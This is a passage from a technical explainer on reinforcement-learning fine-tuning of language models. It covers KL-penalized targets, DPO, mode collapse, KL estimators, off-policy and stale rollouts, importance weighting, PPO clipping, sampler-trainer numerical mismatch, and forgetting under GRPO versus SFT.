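so the reward of a response can be read off from how much more likely the optimal policy makes it. DPO, which trains on pairs of responses, combines this with a common assumption about human judgement: people prefer y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the two-action example. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels in the difference. DPO then puts the network π_θ in place of the unknown p_β and minimizes

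−log σ(β · log(π_θ(y) / π_base(y)) − β · log(π_θ(y′) / π_base(y′)))

over recorded pairs in which people preferred y to y′. This takes neither a separate reward model nor new rollouts.

Suppose a correct response has a reward 1 higher than a wrong one, so that people prefer it 73% of the time. With β = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the ratio of the correct response's probability to the wrong one's is e² ≈ 7.4 times what it was under the base model, as in the tilted distribution. But if every recorded judgement favours the correct response, no finite ratio minimizes the loss, and training keeps increasing the ratio whatever the value of β.

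Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, fits the rearranged formula directly by least squares and proves that any data covering every possible response identify the same target, provided the network can represent it. The target therefore doesn't depend on where the data came from. But no dataset covers every response of a language model, and if the network cannot represent the target, the best fit depends on which responses the data contain most often.

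### Accuracy for a given β

With rewards of 1 and 0, the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct response by e^(1/β). If the base model is correct with probability q, the target is correct with probability

q · e^(1/β) / (1 − q + q · e^(1/β)).

| Base model's success rate | Target with β = 0.5 | Target with β = 0.1 | Target with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 45% | 99.96% | almost 100% |
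| One in a million | 0.0007% | 2% | 99.8% |

The jump from 2% to 99.8% in the last row comes from a trade-off between reward and penalty. If the base model answers correctly one time in a million, a model that always answers correctly has a divergence of log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 from it. With β = 0.1 the penalty is 1.38, which exceeds the reward of 1, but with β = 0.05 it is 0.69, which is less than the reward. The target with β = 0.05 exists even if the learner never samples a correct response and so never moves towards it.

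A developer who uses the same β for a list of problems therefore sets a different target accuracy for each one. Dymetman suggests choosing the target accuracy first and calculating β from it. For a target of 90%, β would be 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time.

These figures assume that the penalty is subtracted from plain expected reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which at least doubles the reward's weight relative to the penalty when groups are large. Its target is therefore at least as accurate as the one the formula gives with β halved. Correct responses still have the same probabilities relative to each other as in the base model.

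### Training time in place of a penalty

Under the replicator equation, a run without any penalty passes through the same tilted distributions one after another, because after time t

π_t(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(r(y) · t).

This is the tilted distribution with β = 1/t. In the example, the run reaches the target for β = 0.5 at t = 2 and the target for β = 0.05 at t = 20. Stopping the run at either time gives the same model as training to convergence with the corresponding KL penalty.

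A run with a KL penalty passes through the same distributions as a run without one, but more slowly, and eventually stops at p_β. At time t, it has reached the tilted distribution given by replacing 1/β in p_β with (1 − e^(−βt))/β. For β = 0.04 and t = 5, this coefficient is 4.5, compared with 5 without a penalty, so a small penalty hardly affects a short run. In a very long run, the coefficient levels off at 1/β = 25.

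The plain gradient on softmax logits follows a different path, because it widens the gap between pairing and adding one by one, while every tilted distribution keeps their ratio at 3:1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls stopping at a chosen divergence a form of implicit KL regularization, but doubts that the formal result of Korbak and colleagues extends to it. That doubt is justified in general, though the result does extend to the replicator equation. The difference may be small in practice. The paper cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit penalty raised the reward model's score at a given divergence, but not the true reward.

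In experiments by Bai and colleagues, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the base model throughout training. Korbak and colleagues note that their Bayesian account does not yet explain this. Tilted distributions have exactly this property if the rewards of the base model's responses are normally distributed. With standard deviation s, tilting raises the average reward by s²/β at a divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s times the square root of twice the divergence. This would explain the pattern if real training stays close to the tilted distributions, but training with the softmax gradient need not stay close to them.

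### The filtered model

As β falls, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model, which is the base model restricted to correct responses and rescaled. Dymetman shows that, of all distributions that give only correct responses, the filtered model diverges least from the base model. These distributions all score equally when β is exactly zero, but with any β above zero, the penalty makes the filtered model score highest among them.

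A developer cannot simply replace p_β with the filtered model in the training objective. Every ordinary language model gives wrong responses some probability, so its divergence from the filtered model is infinite.

A network may also be unable to represent the filtered model, and Dymetman argues that a small β can then favour lopsided policies. In his example, the base model gives five possible responses probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three are correct, so the filtered model's probabilities are 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0. The table gives the penalized scores of four candidate policies, calculated from his probabilities.

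| Candidate | Correct | Score, β = 0.1 | Score, β = 0.05 | Score, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 100% | 0.931 | 0.965 | 0.993 |
| Filtered model mixed with 7% wrong responses | 93% | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.926 |
| 88% on the third response, a little on all the others | 98% | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.968 |
| Always the first response | 100% | 0.770 | 0.885 | 0.977 |

The filtered model always ranks first. If the network cannot represent it, which of the other three is best depends on β. The mixture is nearly identical to the filtered model, but the lopsided policy ranks above it when β is below about 0.064, because its five-point lead in accuracy then outweighs its greater distance from the base model. Below about 0.019, always giving the first response ranks higher still.

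Dymetman also trained a very small model in which such a collapse occurs. A response consists of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and is correct if the first and last match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible responses. The base model gets about 35% right. The trained network generates the last digit from the middle digit alone, so it cannot copy the first, but it can always be correct by repeating one digit throughout. With β = 0.2, it gave 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases, and with β = 0.1 it gave 000 alone in 97%.

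The network's limits explain only the first part of this collapse. A network of this kind that is always right can give at most three different responses, because the middle digit must determine the other two. But a policy that gives 000, 111 and 222 in their base-model proportions is as accurate as one that always gives 000, and it is closer to the base model, so it scores higher at every β. The network can represent this policy, so gradient ascent must have failed to reach the best policy available. Dymetman found the same problem in a network that could represent the filtered model exactly. The network still collapsed when training started from the base model with a small β, but it collapsed much less when training started from the solution for a moderate β.

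Reversing the divergence gives a usable objective, because D(filtered ‖ π) is finite for an ordinary language model. Minimizing it amounts to SFT on correct responses sampled from the base model. This objective penalizes a network for giving any correct response too little probability. But in the three-digit model, the network that minimizes it is right only 39% of the time, so it loses most of the accuracy in exchange for wider coverage. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), which Dymetman co-wrote, uses a family of divergences that lie between the two directions to trade accuracy against coverage.

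### Is the target itself too narrow?

Even a perfectly trained network can give almost no variety if its target has none. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the ratio between two responses in the tilted distribution:

log(p_β(y₁) / p_β(y₂)) = log(π_base(y₁) / π_base(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β.

If the base model gives two responses the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the target with β = 0.001 makes the higher-reward response about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this value of β as common. A reward model rarely gives two good essays exactly the same score, so such a target in effect contains only one of them.

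When rewards and base probabilities both differ, β determines which response ends up more probable. In one of the paper's simulations, the more common of two good responses had a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one had a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the rarer response becomes the more probable one when β falls below 0.132, and in the simulation this happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

When two responses have equal rewards, the last term of the formula is zero, so the target keeps the base model's ratio between their probabilities for any β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse too, because they want a target in which every high-reward response is likely, but the base model already had this imbalance. With rewards of 1 and 0, the tilt raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so the target cannot explain why a correct response becomes rarer during training.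 That drop must come from the update rule, sampling noise or the limits of the network.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, changes the rewards so that all good responses are equally likely in the target. It picks a good response that the base model gives often, then raises the reward of each rarer good response by β times the difference between the two responses' log probabilities under the base model. In the running example with β = 0.5, the rarer correct response, adding one by one, gets a bonus of 0.5 · log 3 ≈ 0.55. The new target gives each correct response 44% and wrong responses 12%. In their experiments on language models and molecule-generating models, this increased both quality and diversity.

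Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, instead blame the direction of the divergence. They say that minimizing D(π ‖ target) makes a policy concentrate on the first good solution it finds, whereas minimizing D(target ‖ π) would make it cover all good solutions. GX-Chen and colleagues respond to this common view by arguing that a sufficiently flexible model reaches the same optimum in either direction. Both can be right, because the direction matters when the network cannot match the target, and can also affect the course of training when the network can match it.

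Li and colleagues' method adds a term to GRPO that compares the policy's preferences within each group with preferences based on the rewards. On difficult optimization problems such as route planning, it raised average solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9% of a reference level. This result does not establish what causes collapse, because the added term is a squared error, not the divergence they argue for.

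### Estimators that change the penalty

Training software estimates the KL penalty from sampled responses, and a correct estimate of the penalty can still give the wrong gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two common estimators, K1 and K3. If w is a token's probability under the base model divided by its probability under the current model, then K1 is −log w and K3 is w − 1 − log w. Both equal the true divergence on average, but K3 is less noisy.

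Developers can subtract the KL estimate from the reward or add it to the loss. In the second case, the estimate's gradient leaves out how θ changes the probability of sampling each response.

| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient; stable training | Zero gradient on average; unstable training |
| K3 | Wrong gradient; training collapsed | Wrong gradient; stable training |

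K1 in the loss has no effect on average, because its gradient is the score, whose mean is zero, but it still adds noise. Shah and colleagues trained two language models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on maths problems. With K1 in the loss, training was unstable at two values of β for one model and at all but one value for the other. The models trained with K1 in the reward performed best, both on maths and on science questions outside the training material.

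GRPO as usually implemented puts K3 in the loss. For a response that consists of a single choice, this gives the gradient of D(π_base ‖ π_θ), the reverse of the intended divergence. Training still has a fixed target, but it is a different one, in which GX-Chen and colleagues show that response y has probability β · π_base(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the base model is right once in a million and β = 0.1, this target is right about 90% of the time, compared with 2% for the target of the intended divergence. In longer responses, the penalty at each token depends on the tokens before it, and the update leaves out how θ changes the probabilities of those earlier tokens. The update then need not be the gradient of any function, like the updates that Nota and Thomas analysed.

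### When the reference model moves or disappears

Some methods periodically replace the base model in the penalty with the current policy. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang et al., 2026) uses such resets in a method that scored up to six percentage points higher than DAPO on competition maths, though the method also includes other changes.

If training reaches its target before each reset, the result is still predictable. Each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so two stages with β = 0.1 have the same target as one with β = 0.05. A single reset therefore raises the target from 2% to 99.8% for the base model that is right once in a million. If the developer resets the reference earlier, the next target depends on the policy at that point. Suppose chance and the softmax gradient have moved the ratio of pairing to adding one by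 one from 3:1 to 10:1. The old penalty would have pulled the ratio back to 3:1, but the new one preserves 10:1.

Zhang's *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* measures the penalty from whichever copy of the model generated each response, so every copy has its own target. When β is large, each target is only a small step from its copy, and a long series of steps that each reach their target approximates the replicator equation.

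Developers have also adjusted β during training. An early method, described in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, raised β when the divergence was above a chosen level and lowered it when the divergence was below that level. The target need not move when β changes this way, because only one tilted distribution has the chosen divergence for a given base model and reward.

According to the same lecture, developers now mostly use a small constant β, and many recipes for training on checkable answers have no KL term. Training without a KL term has no unique target among the distributions that give only correct responses. If there were no sampling noise, the base model, reward, update rule and stopping time would still determine the result.

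## What lies between a fixed dataset and fully on-policy training?

Many methods lie between SFT, which never changes its dataset, and fully on-policy reinforcement learning, which replaces its data after every update. They exist mainly because rollouts take a lot of compute. Garg (2024) points out in the lecture slides *Policy Gradients* that an on-policy method needs new samples whenever the policy changes, even slightly, whereas an off-policy method can keep improving with old ones. Language models add a scheduling problem. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* that if the trainer has to wait for a whole batch, hardware sits idle until the model finishes the longest response.

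The candidates here are mostly parameter settings. On a fixed task, the expected reward J(θ) of each setting doesn't depend on how the developer collects the data. The methods differ in whose behaviour the data record, which affects how well an update follows the slope of J.

| Method | Source of the responses | What stays fixed | What moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or other models, before training | Responses | Only the model |
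| Offline reinforcement learning | Other policies, before training | Rollouts and their rewards | The model and its estimates of how good actions are |
| DPO on stored preferences | Pairs of responses with recorded judgements | Pairs, judgements and reference model | Only the model |
| Rounds of sampling and refitting | The model at the start of the round | Responses within a round | The dataset, at each new round |
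| Replay of old rollouts | Many earlier copies of the model | Text of each stored rollout | The mixture of copies |
| Several updates per batch (PPO) | The model before the first of these updates | The batch, for a few updates | The batch, after those updates |
| Asynchronous training | A copy that is some updates old | The copy, until the next refresh | The gap between the model and the copy |
| One update per fresh batch | The current model | Problems and checker | Responses, at every update |

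The order of the lower rows depends on the settings. With four updates per batch, PPO's data are at most three updates old, while asynchronous runs have used rollouts from one to several hundred updates old.

### Learning from someone else's situations

A classic argument for using the learner's own data comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed in 2011 that the learner's mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a learner errs once in 1,000 steps in situations that the expert would reach, but gets every step wrong after its first error because the situations are then unfamiliar. It makes about 4.9 mistakes on average over 100 steps and about 18.8 over 200, nearly four times as many.

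Their remedy was to let the learner act, ask the expert for the right action in each situation the learner reached, add these examples to the dataset and retrain. If the learner then errs only once in 1,000 steps in the situations it reaches itself, it makes on average 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200. The general result also requires that a single mistake does limited harm if the expert takes over afterwards. Language models have the same problem, because each token depends on the tokens before it. SFT on flawless solutions alone doesn't train a model to continue after a mistake.

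A dataset that includes a learner's mistakes and recoveries does not necessarily solve this. Ostrovski and colleagues tested such data on Atari games in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An active network chose the moves and learned from the results, while a passive network with the same architecture learned from the same stream of data without choosing any moves. The passive network generally failed to learn the games adequately. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different moves in over 75% of situations, on average across 57 games.

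The two networks gave similar values to the moves that the active one usually chose, but agreed less about other moves. If the active network overrates a move, it tries the move and gets evidence against it. The passive network may overrate a different move, one that rarely appears in the data. Both networks learn by estimating the values of moves, so the effect may differ in size for policy gradients. Still, the experiment separates what a dataset contains from how well it addresses a particular learner's errors.

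### Preference training with and without new responses

In 2024, Tang, Guo and colleagues found a related gap between online preference training, which collects judgements on new responses, and offline training on stored pairs. The online models were clearly better. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the stored data convincingly explained the gap by itself, and larger networks did not remove it. The offline models were better at telling which of two responses people preferred, but worse at writing good responses.

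This can happen with DPO because its loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two stored responses. Suppose the preferred response falls from 0.30 to 0.03 and the rejected one from 0.10 to 0.001. Their ratio rises from 3 to 30, so the loss falls. But a probability of 0.369 has moved to other responses, and the stored pair contains no information about whether those are any good. A learner that keeps sampling would soon produce some of them and have them judged.

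Work in 2025 and 2026 suggests that the data need not be perfectly fresh. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, derive an update of the same type as GRPO's without assuming that the current model generated the data. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, go further with a method called OAPL, which fits the tilted distribution directly. A copy of the model generates a group of G responses, and the method estimates the constant

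V = β · log[(1/G) · Σ exp(r(y)/β)].

Training then minimizes the squared difference between β · log(π_θ(y) / π_copy(y)) and r(y) − V. For a group of eight responses to the sum, two of them correct, and β = 0.5, V is 0.48. The loss is lowest when each correct response is 2.85 times as likely as under the copy and each wrong one is 0.385 times as likely. The probabilities still sum to 1, since 0.25 · 2.85 + 0.75 · 0.385 = 1. The target stays the same until the developer replaces the copy with the current model, which starts the next round.

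On competition maths, OAPL refreshed its copy only every 50 updates and did better than GRPO trained on data at most one update old. It also learned stably with a refresh every 100 updates. For programming, Ritter and colleagues used two rounds, the first of about 400 updates. The resulting model used about 200,000 training responses and matched DeepCoder, an openly available model trained on 650,000 with a variant of GRPO. However, they reported the best of four checkpoints and could not reproduce DeepCoder's published accuracy.

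These results do not contradict those of Tang and colleagues, because even the programming experiment replaced its data once with responses from the partly trained model. They show that, with a suitable loss, replacing the data occasionally can be enough. The comparison changes both the loss and the age of the data, so it does not show that old data are better than fresh data. Zhang's proof that any data covering every possible response identify the same target is also consistent with both results, because stored pairs cover only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and a new round adds responses of the kind the model has since begun to produce.

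### The source of the data and the source of the target

In Ross and colleagues' method, the learner determines which situations enter the dataset, but a fixed expert provides the right actions. More generally, either the data or the target can change during training while the other stays fixed.

| | Fixed target | Target that depends on the learner |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed data** | SFT | Offline methods that use the learner's own estimates of later rewards as targets |
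| **The learner's data** | On-policy distillation from a fixed teacher; KL-penalized training with a fixed checker and base model | Self-distillation from a moving average of the learner |

On-policy distillation trains a model, the student, on responses that it writes itself. At each token, a stronger model, the teacher, computes probabilities for the next token, and training reduces the divergence between the two models' probabilities. For example, after writing "1 + 20 =", the student might give 21 a probability of 70%, while the teacher gives it 99%. If both models put the rest on the same wrong number, the divergence of the student from the teacher at this token is 0.78. The student gets a signal like this at every token, whereas a checker gives it one number for the whole response.

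The student's data change after every update, but the teacher's distribution does not. If the student can match the teacher, doing so is optimal whatever texts the student generates, because the divergence is zero at every token only when the two match. If the student is too small to match the teacher, the best compromise depends on which texts it generates most often.

Self-distillation removes the fixed teacher. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) analyses a version in which the teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's, and the teacher's prompt includes one of the student's correct responses as a demonstration. The paper proves that if the teacher is instead the fixed base model, the optimal student favours responses that the demonstrations make more likely. This can change the proportions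 of different correct responses, even though a checker would reward them equally.

In the running example, pairing is three times as common as adding one by one, so 75% of the demonstrations use pairing. Suppose a demonstration doubles the probability of its own approach and halves that of the other. With no KL penalty, the optimal ratio of pairing to adding one by one is then 6:1. If the student reaches this ratio and becomes the new teacher, 86% of demonstrations use pairing and the next target ratio is about 16:1, assuming demonstrations have the same effect as before. In the tilted distribution of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, the ratio would stay at 3:1.

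Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to find paths through graphs with several valid routes, some short and some long. Self-distillation did well with one attempt per graph, but further attempts added little. It failed completely on test graphs where only some of the routes still led to the goal, while models trained with GRPO solved some of these graphs. All runs used a KL penalty.

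### Importance weights

Old rollouts come from the wrong distribution, but a learner can correct for this if it knows the probabilities. Suppose an older copy of the model answered the sum 100 times, and each kind of response came up exactly as often as expected. Training has since changed the probabilities. The importance weight of a response is its current probability divided by its probability under the copy that generated it:

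w(y) = π_θ(y | x) / π_old(y | x).

| Response | Old rollouts | Old probability | Current probability | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2 | 60 |
| Adding one by one | 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Wrong | 60 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 35 |

Counting the old rollouts equally gives an expected reward of 0.40. Weighting them gives 0.65, the correct value for the current model. The same weights make the gradient estimate unbiased. Without the weights, the average update at θ depends on which older copy generated the data, so two runs could reach the same θ, with the same J(θ), and then move in different directions.

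The correction works only for responses that were sampled from the old copy. If the current model gives a solution 10% of the time and the old copy gave it once in a million, its weight is 100,000, but 100 rollouts from the old copy will almost certainly not contain it.

The problem is much worse for long responses, because a response's weight is the product of the ratios of all its tokens. Suppose the old copy gave two options equal probability at each token, and the current model gives one of them a slightly higher probability. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted rollouts that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. As a share of the batch, it is 1 divided by the average squared weight.

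| Tokens in the response | Effective share, current model prefers one option 51–49 | Effective share, 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.6% | 68% |
| 100 | 96% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 67% | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 1.8% | practically 0 |

With a 60–40 preference and 1,000 tokens, a typical rollout has a weight of about one in a billion. The weights still average 1 in theory, but only because of rollouts so rare that no real batch would contain them.

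Practical systems therefore often multiply each token's update by that token's ratio alone. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this corrects for the change in how often the model chooses the next token, but not for the change in how often it produces the text before it. If the current model starts with pairing twice as often as the old copy did, every later token of a pairing solution should count double, but its own ratio may be close to 1, which leaves its weight almost unchanged. Truncated importance sampling also caps the ratios, often at 2. Using per-token ratios and capping them both introduce some bias but greatly reduce variance.

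### What PPO's clipping does

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, samples a batch and usually makes several updates on it. GRPO takes its clipping rule from PPO. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability before the first update on the batch. For a token with advantage A, PPO maximizes

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where clip replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. A common value of ε is 0.2.

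Suppose a token starts at a probability of 0.30. The update pushes the probability up until it reaches 0.36 if the token's advantage is positive, or down until it reaches 0.24 if the advantage is negative. If other updates have moved the probability in the wrong direction, the minimum in the formula ensures that this update still pushes it back.

The clipping margin is relative, so it restricts rare tokens more in absolute terms. A token with probability 0.001 reaches the limit at 0.0012, whereas a token with probability 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Clipping is therefore another way in which reinforcement depends on what the model already does, and some recipes raise the upper limit for this reason.

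Clipping does not guarantee that the policy stays close to the old one. Ritter and colleagues point out that ρ equals 1 for every token at the first update, so a single large step can move the policy far from the old one before any clipping happens. Once a token's ρ is beyond the limit, its gradient is zero, so that token does not help move the policy back.

The choice of probability for the denominator also matters. *Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) reports runs in which an old copy of the model generated the responses, but the trainer recomputed the "old" probabilities with the current parameters just before each update. Each batch was used for only one update, so ρ was always 1. Clipping never took effect in 21 runs, although the divergence between the old copy and the learner reached 7 to 9 per token in some of them. Some runs also used truncated importance sampling, but those that relied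 on clipping alone had no working correction for old data.

### The same parameters can give two policies

Training is often slightly off-policy even with one update per fresh batch, because most developers sample responses with one program, such as vLLM, and compute updates with another, such as FSDP. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that the two can assign very different probabilities to the same token even when they use the same parameters. In extreme cases, one gave a token a probability of 1 and the other gave it 0.

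The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 when added from left to right, but 1,010 when the fours are added first. Different programs add in different orders, and the same program may change the order when the batch size changes.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example of the mismatch in an eight-billion-parameter model. After "The problem states", the sampling program ranked "that" first, while the training program ranked a colon and a line break first. To isolate the effect of the mismatch, the paper introduces a sampler that reproduces the trainer's probabilities exactly. With the ordinary sampler, a 30-billion-parameter model improved at first, but after step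 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With the exact sampler, the reward kept rising and reached 0.753.

A smaller test checked whether updates changed each token's probability in the intended direction. With the ordinary sampler, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved the wrong way, while all moved the right way with the exact sampler.

When the candidates are parameter settings, this means that θ does not quite determine the score. The same parameters can have a slightly different expected reward in vLLM than in FSDP, so the sampling software must stay fixed, along with the problems and the checker. Besides aligning the two programs, developers can use truncated importance weights or the FP16 number format, which loses less to rounding than the usual BF16. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes both remedies.

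### Why old data and rounding errors need different corrections

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, divide the mismatch between sampler and trainer into two parts. One is the numerical difference that remains when both have the same parameters, which stays about the same throughout training. The other comes from the sampler's old parameters and grows because every update moves the learner further from them.

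Subtracting the average reward can make this second part grow faster. On-policy, the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged, but only because the score ∇ log π averages zero under the policy's own probabilities. Suppose that in the two-action example the current model picks the good action with probability 0.6, while the sampler picks it with probability 0.5. The score is +0.4 for the good action and −0.6 for the bad one, so it averages −0.1 over the sampler's rollouts. An advantage of +1 for both actions would lower θ on average and bring the learner back towards the sampler, while an advantage of −1 for both would raise θ and widen the gap. Once the current probability reached 0.7, this unwanted push would be twice as strong.

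In GRPO, the advantages of whole responses average zero, but after a mistake in a solution they are negative on average because most continuations lead to a wrong answer. Li and colleagues compared importance weights with a correction that subtracts the sampler's average score at each token. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 updates on Countdown, a number puzzle. In one condition the sampler used low-precision arithmetic, and in the other it kept the initial parameters throughout.

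| Correction | Accuracy, low-precision sampler | Accuracy, sampler never refreshed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance weights, capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Centred scores | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

On-policy training started at 8.2% and reached 46.5%. Centring the scores was therefore enough to correct for the rounding errors, but no correction made up for a sampler that was never updated from the starting parameters. The test had only 64 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

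With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, importance weighting began to fail at update 11, exactly when the effective sample size fell below half the batch. Li and colleagues propose refreshing the sampler at this point. Their method kept the trained model's divergence from on-policy models to at most twice that between two independent on-policy runs. A divergence this small does not guarantee equal performance, since the smaller model reached only 31.7% with this method.

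### How old can rollouts be?

The age of data, counted in updates, is only a rough guide to how off-policy the data is, because ten small updates may move the token probabilities less than one large one. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) distinguishes policy lag, the number of updates since the sampler's parameters were current, from policy drift, how far the token probabilities have moved since then.

Song and colleagues measured this trade-off for GRPO without extra corrections for old data. They trained Llama models with one and three billion parameters on maths problems, and varied the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes of the sampler. The table gives the update at which the reward collapsed, and the results were identical for both models.

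| Learning rate | Refresh every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | No collapse | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | No collapse | No collapse | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate. Runs were stable when this product was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or higher. In longer tests, a run at 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ also stayed stable for about 1,400 updates. The time to collapse depended only on the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate may therefore only delay the collapse, and a run that still looks stable after 200 updates may collapse at 320. The measurements are coarse, since Song and colleagues could detect a collapse only at the next refresh and ran most settings only once.

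The threshold varies between setups. Pan trained a different model on easier maths problems with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and a refresh every 64 updates. The product of learning rate and refresh interval was 40 times the value at which the Llama models collapsed, yet uncorrected GRPO still reached 74–78% accuracy after 100 updates. In a longer run, it peaked at 82% and ended at 72%. With a refresh every 96 updates, it fell to 10–28% in all three runs, while truncated importance sampling ended at 76–79%.

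*GAC* (2026) also finds that older data does more damage. On an eight-billion-parameter model, existing off-policy methods scored four to five points below on-policy training when rollouts were 16 updates old, and ordinary GRPO collapsed at 32 updates. The paper's method detects when successive updates point in nearly the same direction and limits the part they share. It reached 53.7% with rollouts 16 updates old, compared with 53.8% for on-policy training.

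Replay goes further by deliberately keeping old rollouts. *Squeeze the Soaked Sponge* combines current and past rollouts, makes more updates per batch, and penalizes distance from both the base model and the preceding policy. In *Buffer Matters*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reuse good past responses and retest the model on problems that were hard for it. Reusing the same responses repeatedly may do more harm than using old ones. In one of Pan's set-ups, a coding mistake made the first 33 updates reuse the same 48 responses, and every run with truncated importance sampling later fell to zero reward. After Pan gave each update a different batch of equally old responses, truncated importance sampling learned steadily.

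Old rollouts also tend to come from harder problems than fresh ones, because hard problems need longer responses, which are more likely to be unfinished when the parameters change. In *DORA* (2026), fresh responses passed 58.9% of the time and responses one update old passed 55.6%, but the gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) notes that discarding the oldest rollouts may therefore shift training towards easier problems with shorter responses. J(θ) is a fixed function only if each problem's share of the training data stays the same, but in a system that discards old rollouts, that share depends on the length of the learner's responses.

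## Does on-policy data lead to a different model than a fixed dataset does?

Usually it does, and the difference is clearest on tasks outside the training data. A language model that learns to answer chemistry questions may get worse at programming, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In 2025, three groups reported that on-policy reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The candidates here are output distributions on the new task, and many of them solve it equally well. Training can therefore end at different ones, and the groups disagree about why reinforcement learning ends at one that causes less forgetting.

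### How much each method forgets

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an openly available language model, on three new tasks: maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For each task, they trained dozens of copies with SFT and with GRPO, varying the learning rate and other settings. GRPO used rewards of 1 and 0 and no KL penalty, so its objective did not favour staying close to the base model. For maths and chemistry, the SFT solutions came from two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, and all had the right final answer. Shenfeld and colleagues then tested every copy on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming.

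At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had lost almost no performance on the old ones, while the SFT models had lost a lot. The gap was widest in maths, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp decline on the old tasks. A robot model with 7 billion parameters showed the same pattern when it was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers. In chemistry, SFT had the same trade-off between new and old tasks at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

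To run many more experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task from images of handwritten digits. A small network has to name any digit with the same parity as the one pictured, so for a picture of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all count as correct. The network had also learned to recognize items of clothing, and the researchers measured forgetting by how much accuracy it lost on them.

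The best predictor of forgetting was the divergence D(π_base ‖ π_θ), averaged over inputs from the new task. A quadratic curve in this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R²) in the toy task and 71% in the language models. In the toy task, the divergence in the other direction, D(π_θ ‖ π_base), accounted for 93%, and measures of how far the parameters had moved accounted for 34–58%.

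In the toy task, reinforcement learning and SFT on two different sets of correct labels all fell on the same curve. This is more informative than a correlation between divergence and forgetting across runs that differed only in how long they trained, which would be unsurprising because longer training increases both.

### On-policy data or negative examples?

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the current model's responses and makes the worse ones less probable. Lai and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), attribute the reduced forgetting to how the method computes advantages. Shenfeld and colleagues read this as a claim about negative examples. To separate the effect of negative examples from that of on-policy data, they compared four methods on the chemistry task.

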